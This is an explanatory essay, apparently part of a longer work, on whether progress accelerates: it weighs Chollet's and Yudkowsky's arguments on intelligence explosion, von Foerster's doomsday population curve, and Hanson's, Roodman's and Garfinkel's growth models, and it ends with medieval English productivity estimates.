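These figures cannot settle whether progress accelerated. Patent counts depend on how many people work as inventors and on what the law lets them patent, and a trivial improvement counts as much as a revolutionary machine. The codes reflect examiners' judgements of what is new.

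### Simultaneous invention and the burden of knowledge

If discoveries depend on existing parts, several people should often make the same discovery soon after the parts become available. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. The best-known cases include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both proposed. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that such cases are the norm in science.

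This pattern of independent discovery suggests that individual genius matters less than the surrounding state of knowledge. If Newton had died young, Europe would still have had calculus from Leibniz. The pattern also supports the growth models' assumption that researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work.

But simultaneous discovery does not prove that discoveries become inevitable once the parts exist. Imagine that 1,000 people work on each problem and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving it. By luck alone, two or more people will solve about 26% of the problems, one person will solve 37%, and nobody will solve the other 37%. Historians who list the duplicated discoveries cannot include the ones that everyone missed, many of which more or better researchers would still find.

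Surrounding knowledge can also slow people down. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as a field grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it. He called this the *burden of knowledge*. Newcomers can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but narrow specialists need larger teams. Jones found that US inventors had become older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in large teams. These trends fit his explanation, although better communication could also have made teams larger.

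The burden of knowledge may limit people more than it limits discovery itself. Every new scientist has to start learning from nothing, whereas an AI system can pass on a copy of what it has learned. Even Thorstad accepts that AI systems are good at handling large stocks of knowledge.

### Chollet's argument

François Chollet argues that an intelligence explosion is implausible because discovery depends on its surroundings. He made the argument most fully in a 2017 essay, which he lists as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the essay at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

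Chollet argues that intelligence is always suited to particular problems and surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had no books or mathematics. He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain equally exceptional power over the world. He infers that people's surroundings now limit their achievements more than their brains do.

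He also argues that most of humanity's problem-solving ability lies outside any one brain, in tools, books, computers and culture. No individual can build an AI system more intelligent than a person, although civilisation as a whole may eventually do so. He therefore expects that a superhuman AI system could not build a better one by itself. It would contribute to civilisation's wider effort to improve AI, as earlier tools did.

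Finally, Chollet argues that civilisation already improves itself without exploding. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says recursive self-improvement is real, but improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. As the number of researchers grows, they have to spend more time communicating, and new experiments need more expensive equipment because scientists have already done the easy ones. He compares science to a vehicle whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates. Air resistance would still limit its top speed, and without air, another limit would apply.

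### A model of science running out of discoveries

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet uses a small mathematical model to explain why science might advance linearly despite growing resources. He imagines a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers enter the field one at a time, and each has 100 points of effort to spend on whichever remaining discoveries offer the greatest total impact.

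In Chollet's simulations, the first researcher achieved an average impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. He concludes that impact falls exponentially from one researcher to the next, and that science therefore needs exponentially more people to maintain linear progress.

His figures don't support that conclusion. In an exponential decline, the averages would fall by the same percentage each time, but these fall by 61% and then by 21%. A simple calculation shows that early in such a field, total impact should rise with the square root of total effort, so four researchers achieve about twice as much as one. This rule predicts contributions of about 816, 338 and 260, close to the simulated ones. If cumulative effort grows exponentially, total impact also grows exponentially, at half the rate, until the best discoveries start to run out. In this field of 100 discoveries, the square-root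 rule holds for roughly the first 17 researchers.

Chollet then applies his exponential decline to an AI system that improves itself. Each discovery speeds up the system's research, but the next discovery is smaller. If the first is worth 100 points and each later one is worth half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed 200. The system's speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, so progress falls towards zero.

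With the square-root rule, such a system does better but still doesn't explode. If its research speed is proportional to everything it has discovered, the extra speed exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and progress is linear until the discoveries run low. In the notation of the growth models, λ is 1 and β is 2, so the returns to research are one half, and an automated loop would need returns above 1 to explode. This part of Chollet's case still holds after the correction, but it depends on the uniform random values for impact and effort, which he says he chose because he had no data.

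Chollet's argument also depends on a limited supply of discoveries. The theory of recombination suggests that discoveries create opportunities for further discoveries, and Chollet agrees that the transistor opened up a new field. He replies that such breakthroughs also get harder to find, so the supply of possible discoveries grows only linearly. This applies the same assumption to breakthroughs that open new fields, without independent evidence. He accepts that progress could be exponential at first if a field has enough big discoveries, and he describes the model as something from "a random blog".

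### How to judge the significance of a discovery

Chollet's historical claim depends on how he measures progress. He rejects counts of papers and patents because they mostly reflect how many people work in research. In the 2012 essay he relies instead on impressions, for example that computers had become a million times faster since 1960 while knowledge of computer science had grown only a few times broader.

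In the interview, Chollet points to a study by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries. He argues that if scientific output were growing exponentially, the total significance of each decade's discoveries should rise exponentially too, but he describes the graphs as flat across physics, biology and medicine.

Expert ratings are better evidence than one person's impression, but they leave the unit of progress unclear, so the ratings alone can't show whether progress is exponential or linear. If each major discovery doubles what scientists can do, and experts rate every doubling as equally significant, a flat graph of their ratings means exponential progress. If experts instead regard each discovery as adding the same absolute amount, the same graph means linear progress.

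Chollet also suggests that society adjusts the resources it devotes to science so that progress stays linear. When investment falls, easier discoveries remain for anyone willing to pursue them. If this is right, linear progress partly reflects how much people choose to invest, and a sudden large increase in research might change the pace.

### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

Thorstad argues that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary prediction that needs very strong evidence, and that its supporters haven't provided that evidence. His argument doesn't depend on scientific progress being linear.

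He compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are easy to catch, but the remaining ones are warier and swim deeper. Better researchers can fish faster, but the easy fish are still gone. He therefore expects research productivity to fall for AI researchers too, as it has for human researchers in drug development and farming. Mining, building factories and generating electricity could also slow a self-improving system, even if its software improved quickly.

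He adds that intelligence has not kept pace with computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

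A post on Princeton CITP, the blog of a technology policy centre at Princeton University, works out what such diminishing returns would mean for a machine that designs its successors. If the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, a machine a million times as intelligent as the first would improve only six times as fast as one ten times as intelligent. Intelligence would then grow barely faster than linearly. The post calls this pattern very plausible for machine design, but says that nobody can know for sure.

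These arguments make it less safe to assume an explosion, but they don't show that one wouldn't happen. In the growth models, progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. The results for chess and Go also depend on the choice of scale, as Ord pointed out about Elo ratings. The fishing analogy leaves out recombination. A new instrument or theory can allow discoveries that nobody could have made before.

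Thorstad's criticism of the opposing evidence is stronger. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent machines. His example was Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person let him design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, cannot show what would happen over many rounds of improvement.

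### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's central reply is that many of Chollet's arguments would also lead to false conclusions about humans. A chimpanzee's intelligence depends on its surroundings too, yet humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees. He also argues that the limited achievements of human geniuses are weak evidence about machines, because all human brains have nearly the same design, and even Einstein's was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's.

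This answers the argument from high IQs well, but it is less effective against the claim that intelligence lies largely in culture. Humans built their advantage over chimpanzees by accumulating tools and knowledge over thousands of generations, and a person without that inheritance could not build a rocket either.

Yudkowsky's most concrete example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it played far better than any human, although people had accumulated knowledge of the game over centuries. So a system can sometimes do without the culture that people needed. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games quickly and determine immediately who won, so everything the program needed from its surroundings was inside the computer. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and scientific research, but much of science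 still requires slow or expensive experiments to test ideas.

He also disputes how much groups add, because he thinks people combine their efforts inefficiently. In a 1999 game called Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from four chess masters. The game supports this view, although chess players choosing one move together have less opportunity to divide up the work than scientists do.

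Yudkowsky, like Chollet, allows for severe bottlenecks in research. He imagines running AI researchers' minds 1,000 times faster while leaving them with ordinary computers for their experiments, and guesses that progress might become 50 times faster. He also guesses that computers 1,000 times faster, with researchers at their normal speed, would speed up progress by at most a factor of five. These guesses differ from Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, but neither writer offers a measurement.

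Chollet goes too far when he claims that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has done so by finding ways around one shortage after another. But steady exponential growth is not the acceleration in dispute, and the economy also had more and more people and machines. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has looked linear, but he blames human bureaucracy and doubts that a single AI system would suffer from it. He gives little support for this explanation beyond noting that people communicate slowly and have to learn everything from scratch.

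### When the surroundings improve too

Chollet's argument is strongest against the idea that one mind could improve without limit while everything around it stayed the same. But the books, computers and instruments that researchers depend on are products of earlier research. If discoveries also improve these surroundings, the whole system can still accelerate, as in Kremer's loop between food and population.

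If research time were split evenly between proposing ideas and testing them, a machine that proposed ideas instantly would at most double the speed of research, according to Amdahl's law. If some of those ideas led to faster tests, that limit would rise, and the next round of research could be faster still. Further acceleration depends on whether improvements reach the slowest part of the process, and how soon. A new algorithm may speed up other software the same day, but a better microscope must be built before researchers can use it.

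*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) distinguishes the acceleration of a whole society from the self-improvement of a single system. Writing, printing and digital networks let people preserve knowledge, share it and work on more problems at once, so progress could speed up even though each comparable advance required more work. Sunehag reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a stricter case, in which each system helps produce a successor that can make comparable further improvements with less work, or larger ones with the same resources. Ord uses the term much more broadly, for any chain of AI systems that help build their successors, including chains that merely speed up progress or soon fizzle out.

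## World population and output over ten thousand years

If Kremer's loop between food and people operated, growth should have sped up throughout history. The longest records that could show this are estimates of world population and output.

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the three argued that humans are unusual because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster.

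They fitted the estimates with the equation

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Whenever the remaining time halves, the population doubles, and when no time remains, it is infinite. In the notation of the growth models, the feedback exponent p is 1 + 1/0.99, or about 2.01, almost exactly the value that Kremer's loop implies. According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), later researchers with more data found values between 0.7 and 1 in place of 0.99, which would put p between 2 and 2.4.

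The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have used it to predict doomsday to within 30 years, and they believed they could predict it to within about ten. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke, because the equation had a margin of error of five and a half years and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

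### Why population left the curve

The equation gives a population of about 2.8 billion for 1960, slightly below the actual 3 billion. For mid-2023 it gives about 54 billion. The actual population was then 8.06 billion, according to the World Bank figures used in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025).

The gap opened surprisingly late. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. The list in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* includes a 1987 paper from *Science* with the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was still ahead in 1994, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

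The growth rate of world population began to fall long before the total dropped below the curve. The curve required growth of about 1.7% a year in 1968 and 2.9% in 1993. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Cohen, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), puts the peak in the early 1960s. Population had grown faster than the curve required during the 1960s and took about 25 years to lose that lead, so a comparison of totals alone would not have shown the slowdown during that time.

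Growth slowed because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now a little under half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that the earlier acceleration came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children, and that this source of growth had to run out. Suppose a society has 40 births and 38 deaths a year for every thousand people, and so grows by 0.2% a year. If deaths fall to 10, growth rises fifteen-fold to 3%. But even if nobody died, growth couldn't exceed 4% unless the birth rate rose.

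Ediev points out that surveys find people almost everywhere want about two children. This preference for small families broke Kremer's loop. According to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), demographers had also objected that a population's doubling time can't shrink towards zero, since a pregnancy alone takes nine months.

Ediev finds that the equation matches the record from 1600 to the mid-twentieth century extremely well. Ediev thinks it may have captured a real feedback loop, in which more people produced more knowledge and that knowledge helped more people survive, but the fit alone cannot confirm this explanation.

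### The day itself

On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to Kosmo. Researchers had planned to meet in Vienna that day to discuss the value and nonsense of doomsday forecasts at the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*.

The economist Javier Birchenall wrote a comment for *Science*, which had published von Foerster's original paper. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, Birchenall thinks von Foerster's mathematics was sound but that he mistook a temporary pattern for a timeless law. Birchenall makes the same point about current fears of depopulation. If the whole world shrank at Japan's current rate of natural decrease, 0.77% a year, he writes, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. The reported numbers don't quite agree, since a steady decline of 0.77% would still leave about two million people then, but his argument doesn't depend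 on the date.

He extends the warning to forecasts about technology and AI, where progress may be fast and important without being bound to accelerate forever. This is a fair objection to extrapolating a curve, but we can't tell from it whether the feedback behind a particular curve is about to break. For population, that depended on how many children parents wanted.

The extrapolation remains unreliable even when a smooth peak replaces the singularity. Yakovenko refitted the hyperbola to data up to 2023, which put the singularity in 2030, and then modified the end of the curve so that population would instead peak at 8.23 billion that year and then decline. The world population of 8.3 billion in November 2026 already exceeds that peak, although his data series runs slightly lower than the United Nations'. Current projections put the peak at about 10.3 billion, in the 2080s.

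### Kremer's test

Von Foerster and his colleagues drew a curve through the population totals. In 1993 Kremer tested the relationship behind the curve more directly, using estimates going back a million years. He ran a *regression*, which finds the straight line that best relates two quantities, to see how the population's growth rate varied with its size.

Under exponential growth, the growth rate would stay constant as population rose. On von Foerster's curve, each additional billion people raises the annual growth rate by about 0.53 percentage points. Kremer found that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population, which supports a p of about 2 for most of the record. The pattern does not hold for the decades after the 1960s, when population kept rising but its growth rate fell.

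Kremer's test is weaker than its million-year span suggests, because he had figures for only three dates before 10,000 BC, all from one source published in 1960. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, calls these figures speculations and replaces them with estimates based partly on genetic evidence.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson also doubted that history followed one smooth curve. In a paper revised in 2000, he proposed that it consisted of a few long periods of exponential growth, or *growth modes*, each much faster than the one before. In his account, thousands of inventions and disasters within a mode make little difference to the long-run growth rate. Very rarely, a new way of making a living grows so fast that it takes over the economy and sets a new rate.

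Hanson fitted this idea to 54 estimates of world output from two million years ago to the present, measured as the number of people it could keep alive. His first version adds up several exponential curves, as though the old and new economies grew side by side without affecting each other. It needs four curves, one of which has no obvious historical meaning and mainly smooths the transition to industry. He prefers a version with three growth modes that can compete with or assist one another, which makes transitions sharper or more gradual.

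| Growth mode | Doubling time in the simple sum | Doubling time in the preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years, dominant from 4700 BC | 909 years, dominant from 4856 BC |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years, dominant from 1730 | – |
| Industry | 15 years, dominant from 1903 | 6.3 years, dominant from 2020 |

The estimated change from hunting to farming is sharp, which makes sense because both needed the same land and labour. In the preferred version, the change to industry is so gradual that it was only half complete in 2020. Better farming released workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

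The growth modes fit the estimates much better than a hyperbola does. Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the simple sum and 1.7% for the preferred version, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. However, each of his versions has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola like von Foerster's has only three. Extra adjustable numbers usually improve a curve's fit, even if they only help it match errors in the data.

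Growth could still be self-accelerating if it speeds up in occasional jumps from one growth mode to the next. Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. In either case, past growth would cause the next jump. If the jump instead depended on a change in climate or a lucky political event, the data could look the same even though past growth hadn't caused it.

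### Roodman's random histories

Both approaches treat disasters as errors around a curve and so ignore how they change what happens afterwards. If a plague kills a third of the population, fewer people remain to have children or ideas, and growth may stay lower for a long time. David Roodman, who studied the subject for Open Philanthropy, built a model in which such shocks affect later growth.

He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series begins at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, based on an estimated 4 million people at $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion. In the model, the growth rate tends to rise in proportion to output raised to the power of about 0.55, and random events push it up or down. The feedback exponent p is therefore about 1.55. When output doubles, its expected growth rate rises by 46%, and the next doubling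 tends to take about a third less time.

Roodman then ran the model 10,000 times from 10,000 BC to produce alternative histories. In a smaller set of 20 runs, one economy exploded before 3000 BC, while others had not done so by AD 5000. The real series stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the 10,000 runs, so actual history was an ordinary outcome under the model.

Starting from 2019, Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side, and a 1 in 10^69 chance that no explosion ever comes. Such precision means little when the form of the model may be wrong. The range covers random events and uncertainty about the fitted numbers, but not the possibility that growth follows a different rule, as population growth began to do in the 1960s.

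He tested the rule at 14 dates, each time fitting the model only to earlier data and simulating what should come next. If the model were right, the actual outcomes would be spread evenly between high and low percentiles of the simulations. Instead, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and growth up to 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Three such results in a row would occur by chance in only about 1% of sequences of 14. The last four results, all since 1990, were low because growth was slower and steadier than the model predicted from earlier data.

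Recent growth has fallen short of Roodman's curve. In a smooth version of the curve, where the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55 and output becomes infinite in 2047, output would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of 3.7% a year. Roodman notes that total output has slowed less than population because poorer countries such as China have been catching up with richer ones, which they cannot do indefinitely.

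### Garfinkel's critique

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, examined the claim that the growth rate of the world economy was roughly proportional to its size until the twentieth century. He concluded that the evidence for it was weak, partly because many of the figures for ancient times are little better than guesses.

Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones compiled the population estimates that Kremer used for the period after 10,000 BC. As Roodman recounts, they said they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky" and added, "Well, not often." Ancient China and Rome held censuses, but much of the world left no comparable records. Early output figures aren't independent evidence, because economists usually calculated them from the population estimates and an assumed income per person close to the minimum needed to survive.

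The uncertainty matters even more for growth rates than for totals. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, reports that independent estimates for AD 1 differ from their average by up to about 30%. Suppose estimates show the population rising by half over the next thousand years, or 0.04% a year. If the AD 1 population was really 30% higher, growth was only 0.014% a year. If it was 30% lower, growth was 0.076%, more than five times as fast. Such estimates are too uncertain to show whether growth was gently accelerating.

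Nielsen regards the later data as exceptionally good because estimates for AD 400 to 1850 agree to within 10%. But agreement shows accuracy only if the estimates were made independently, and he notes that two of the main compilations rely on virtually the same original sources.

Garfinkel also questions what a regression like Kremer's can establish. Everyone accepts that growth was faster after the Industrial Revolution than before it, but a single jump could explain this without any steady feedback from population to growth. Showing that growth was already accelerating before then requires relying on the data from before about 1500, which are the worst.

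A single jump in the growth rate can look like feedback between population and growth. Suppose that population grows by 0.05% a year until it passes 600 million, then by 0.8% a year, with no feedback in either period. Growth is measured at populations of 5, 50, 200 and 600 million before the jump, and at 1, 1.6 and 2.5 billion after it. In a regression on these seven points, each extra billion people is associated with about 0.37 percentage points more growth, and the fitted line accounts for almost three-quarters of the variation.

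Roodman replied that Kremer had not just drawn a line but also checked whether the errors around it were random. In this example they would not be, since the first four points lie below the line and the next two above it, a sign that the rule is wrong. This is a good defence of Kremer's method, but it supports the smooth hyperbola less, because Roodman's own model made the same kind of non-random errors for the nineteenth century.

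Garfinkel also looked for evidence that didn't depend on the old population estimates. Archaeologists can roughly estimate how many people lived in a region in each period by counting radiocarbon-dated remains. These counts suggest that population growth accelerated separately in different regions as farming reached them, rather than smoothly across the world. The counts are imperfect too, because remains from some places and periods survive better than others.

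He considered Hanson's growth modes the neatest alternative to a hyperbola, but thought growth within each era was more likely irregular, with a rough maximum. He suspected that climate and human evolution explained most changes in population before farming. If he is right, there may be no simple law to extrapolate from.

### How much freedom the ancient data leave

Yakovenko and Nielsen both believe in hyperbolic growth, but their attempts to fit data from the past 12,000 years support Garfinkel's doubts. They use different compilations of the same general kind of evidence and disagree about most of the history.

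Yakovenko finds that population grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BC, taking about three thousand years to triple. Growth then accelerated gradually until around 1700, when it switched to the hyperbola that von Foerster had found. The number of people added each year quadrupled at the switch. Nielsen, in a single-author preprint, finds one hyperbola from 10,000 BC to 500 BC, another from AD 500 to 1200, and a third from AD 1400 to 1950. He denies that industrialisation had any effect on population growth.

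If the first of Nielsen's hyperbolas had continued, the population would have become infinite in about 103 BC. He calculates that growth instead fell from 0.25% a year in 500 BC to less than 0.07% in AD 500. So if his reconstruction is correct, the population had already avoided one singularity two thousand years before von Foerster predicted another. Because the curve has to start again after each long interruption, it is closer to a series of growth modes than to a single law, whatever the shape of each piece.

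The two also disagree about causes. Yakovenko attributes the acceleration after 1700 to fossil fuels, citing a close relationship between population and the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide up to 2000. That relationship is weak evidence, because more people burn more fuel whether or not fuel allowed the population to grow. If he is right, however, part of the acceleration depended on a stock of coal and oil that people had learned to use but had not created.

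### Does the exact exponent matter?

Roodman's main reply was that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel asked whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which would mean a p of 2, but any p above 1 is enough for a singularity.

The exact value of p affects only how long the model takes to reach infinity. At Roodman's estimate of 1.55, this takes about 3.2 times the length of the first doubling, compared with twice that length if p is 2. Evidence that p is not exactly 2 is therefore not evidence against a singularity.

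This reply is mathematically correct, but it does not answer Garfinkel's larger objection. If growth was irregular for thousands of years and then jumped once, no single exponent describes it, and a fitted exponent above 1 is little guide to the future. Roodman conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes, all of which may be in the past. He also observed that nobody had yet found a simple equation that generates such episodes by itself.

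### What the curves imply about the future

Recent growth provides a modest test of the rival curves. The table compares average growth from 2000 to 2019 under each curve, calculated from the published numbers, with actual growth.

| | Growth from 2000 to 2019 | What should come next |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth version of Roodman's curve | 5.1% a year | Ever faster growth, infinite in 2047 |
| Hanson's preferred version | 5.4% a year | A gradual rise towards 11.6% a year |
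| Hanson's simple sum | 4.6% a year | Steady growth of 4.7% a year |
| Actual world output | 3.7% a year | |

All three curves were too high, and the one with no further acceleration came closest. Hanson's figures are true forecasts because he published them before the period began. Roodman fitted his curve to data up to 2019, so it did worse than the comparison suggests. Two decades are a small part of a ten-thousand-year record, but they have the best data.

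Those who think growth follows a smooth hyperbola have to regard the slowdown since the 1960s as temporary. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. Another such burst would require restoring the feedback that falling birth rates broke, which machines that do research might do. Roodman concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as explode, but he doesn't expect output to become infinite.

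If growth comes in distinct modes, a long period of steady growth should be followed by a much larger jump than a hyperbola would produce at the same point. In Hanson's preferred version, each new mode was about 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next jump were as large, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. He thought this could happen within a century, but the estimate rests on only three earlier jumps, and one of those was from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996.

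Roodman noted that an endless series of such modes would again imply a singularity. If each mode grows a hundred times faster than the last and lasts for a similar number of doublings, it also takes about a hundredth of the time, so all the later modes together fit into a finite period. Hanson considers it unreasonable to expect an infinite series and asks only whether there might be one more mode.

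The two views also differ about warning signs. On a smooth hyperbola, growth across the whole economy should rise for decades before anything extraordinary happens. If growth comes in distinct modes, the activity that starts a new mode may be too small to notice at first. Hanson's example is scientific journals, which doubled in number about every 15 years from around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Suppose a new sector doubles every year but makes up only 0.1% of the world economy, while everything else grows by 3% a year. The sector adds about a tenth of a percentage point to world growth in its first year, but seven years later it makes up more than 9% of the economy and adds more than nine points a year.

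## National productivity from medieval England to today

World output can grow faster because people work longer, save more or farm new land, without knowing any more than before. Economists separate technology from these other causes using *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital cannot account for. The essay *Is growth linear not exponential* describes it as a multiplier that makes labour and capital more productive, which economists calculate as a residual. Suppose a country's capital grows by 3% in a year, its labour by 1% and its output by 3%. If capital earns a third of all income, the extra inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points of the growth, and the remaining 1.3 points are productivity growth.

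Productivity is the closest thing in national statistics to the technology level A, so it is a more direct test of whether technology accelerated than population or total output. But productivity is measured as a residual, so it also includes everything else that raises output, such as better laws, foreign trade and colonial exploitation. Like population and output figures, productivity figures alone can't show why growth sped up.

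### England from 1250 to 1870

Nobody measured the output of medieval England, but records of wages and population go back to the thirteenth century. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate productivity. Their method relies on the shortage of land, which makes wages fall as the population rises. In their simplest model,

log(wage) = constant + log A − α·log(population)

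where α is how strongly crowding lowers wages. The Black Death of 1348 provided a way to measure α, because it killed much of the population for reasons unrelated to technology. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gave a value of 0.7, so 1% fewer workers meant wages about 0.7% higher. Any change in wages that population cannot explain then counts as a change in productivity.

Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. With better technology, the same number of people would have earned more, so productivity can't have risen much in three centuries. During the seventeenth century, population and wages began to rise together.

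The estimated growth rates depend on what else the model includes.

| Version of the model | Growth per decade before 1600 | From 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Preferred version, in which land matters less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Productivity takes about 350 years to double at 2% growth per decade, and about 140 years at 5%. Bouscasse and colleagues had estimated the two rates at 3% and 6% in a 2023 draft.

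The preferred version finds much slower productivity growth after 1810 than the other version because it treats the declining importance of land as a separate change. In 1560 about 90% of the energy used in England and Wales came from people, animals, firewood, wind and water, most of which needed land for food, fodder or trees. By 1850 coal supplied 92%, and total energy use had risen almost elevenfold since 1700. The economy could then grow quickly because it depended much less on land. But people reduced that dependence by inventing the steam engine, which is also technological progress. Productivity growth rose about two and a half times around 1810 if the reduced dependence on land counts separately, and about fivefold if it counts as productivity.

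These estimates can't show whether the acceleration was smooth. The model allows the growth rate to change only twice, in 1810 and at one date between 1550 and 1800, so a gradual rise would look like two steps. In the simplest version of the model, growth rose within the middle period, from 3.2% per decade before 1640 to 4.5% after 1680. The estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also uncertain by about one percentage point per decade. Kremer's population figures imply productivity growth of 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500, which is well within that margin.

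Another long series, by the economic historian Gregory Clark, shows English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues instead find that it rose by 96% between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the disagreement to an error in the best-known version of Clark's series, which created a false drop of about a fifth around 1540. Robert Allen's separate estimates for farming also show growth, with a rise of 162% over the same period.

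The English record also suggests that Kremer's feedback loop between food and population was slow. Doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population took 116 to 354 years to recover half its losses, depending on whether the model includes changes in how many days people worked. If population responded this weakly elsewhere, better technology would have taken centuries to produce most of the extra inventors in Kremer's model.

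### Mokyr's two kinds of knowledge

Slow productivity growth after 1600 need not have led to an industrial revolution. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that modest growth could keep wages high for centuries in a farming society, as may have happened in ancient Rome and Song China. Those golden ages ended, but growth in Britain continued, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr has tried to explain why.

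Mokyr distinguishes *propositional knowledge*, or knowing why something works, from *prescriptive knowledge*, or knowing how to do it. In the early nineteenth century, for example, Nicolas Appert preserved food by heating it in sealed containers, although nobody knew why this worked. After Louis Pasteur showed that microbes spoil food, scientists could work out how long to heat each canned product and at what temperature. Prescriptive knowledge also adds to propositional knowledge, since better instruments let scientists see things they could not see before.

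In Mokyr's account, most earlier inventors knew that their techniques worked but not why, so they had to improve them by trial and error and soon ran out of improvements. This changed during the Enlightenment, when natural philosophers increasingly wanted their work to be useful, and societies, journals and encyclopedias made that work easier for craftsmen to find. Britain also had many mechanics skilled enough to build new designs, and its society had become more willing to accept the disruption that new technology caused.

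Like software and chips in Davidson and colleagues' model, the two kinds of knowledge could together sustain growth that neither could sustain alone. A small improvement in communication could turn a temporary burst of invention into lasting growth. For example, if each kind has an exponent of 0.6 on its own level, growth gradually slows when the link between them is 0.3, but can continue at a constant rate when better communication raises the link to 0.4.

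Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress. The other half went to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for their theory of creative destruction, in which new products drive out old ones. The prize committee explained that innovations can follow one another in a self-generating process only if people know both that something works and why. It also emphasised openness to new ideas and change. The committee used "sustained" to mean that growth continues, not that it accelerates. The loop Mokyr describes could be essential to steady growth but too weak to accelerate it.

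Mokyr's theory is hard to test because nobody has measured the two kinds of knowledge over time. English productivity began to rise before the Enlightenment, although Mokyr traces the Enlightenment's cultural roots to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues think the timing fits reasonably well, but note that cultural theories rarely predict exactly when growth should begin.

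### Coal, wages and institutions

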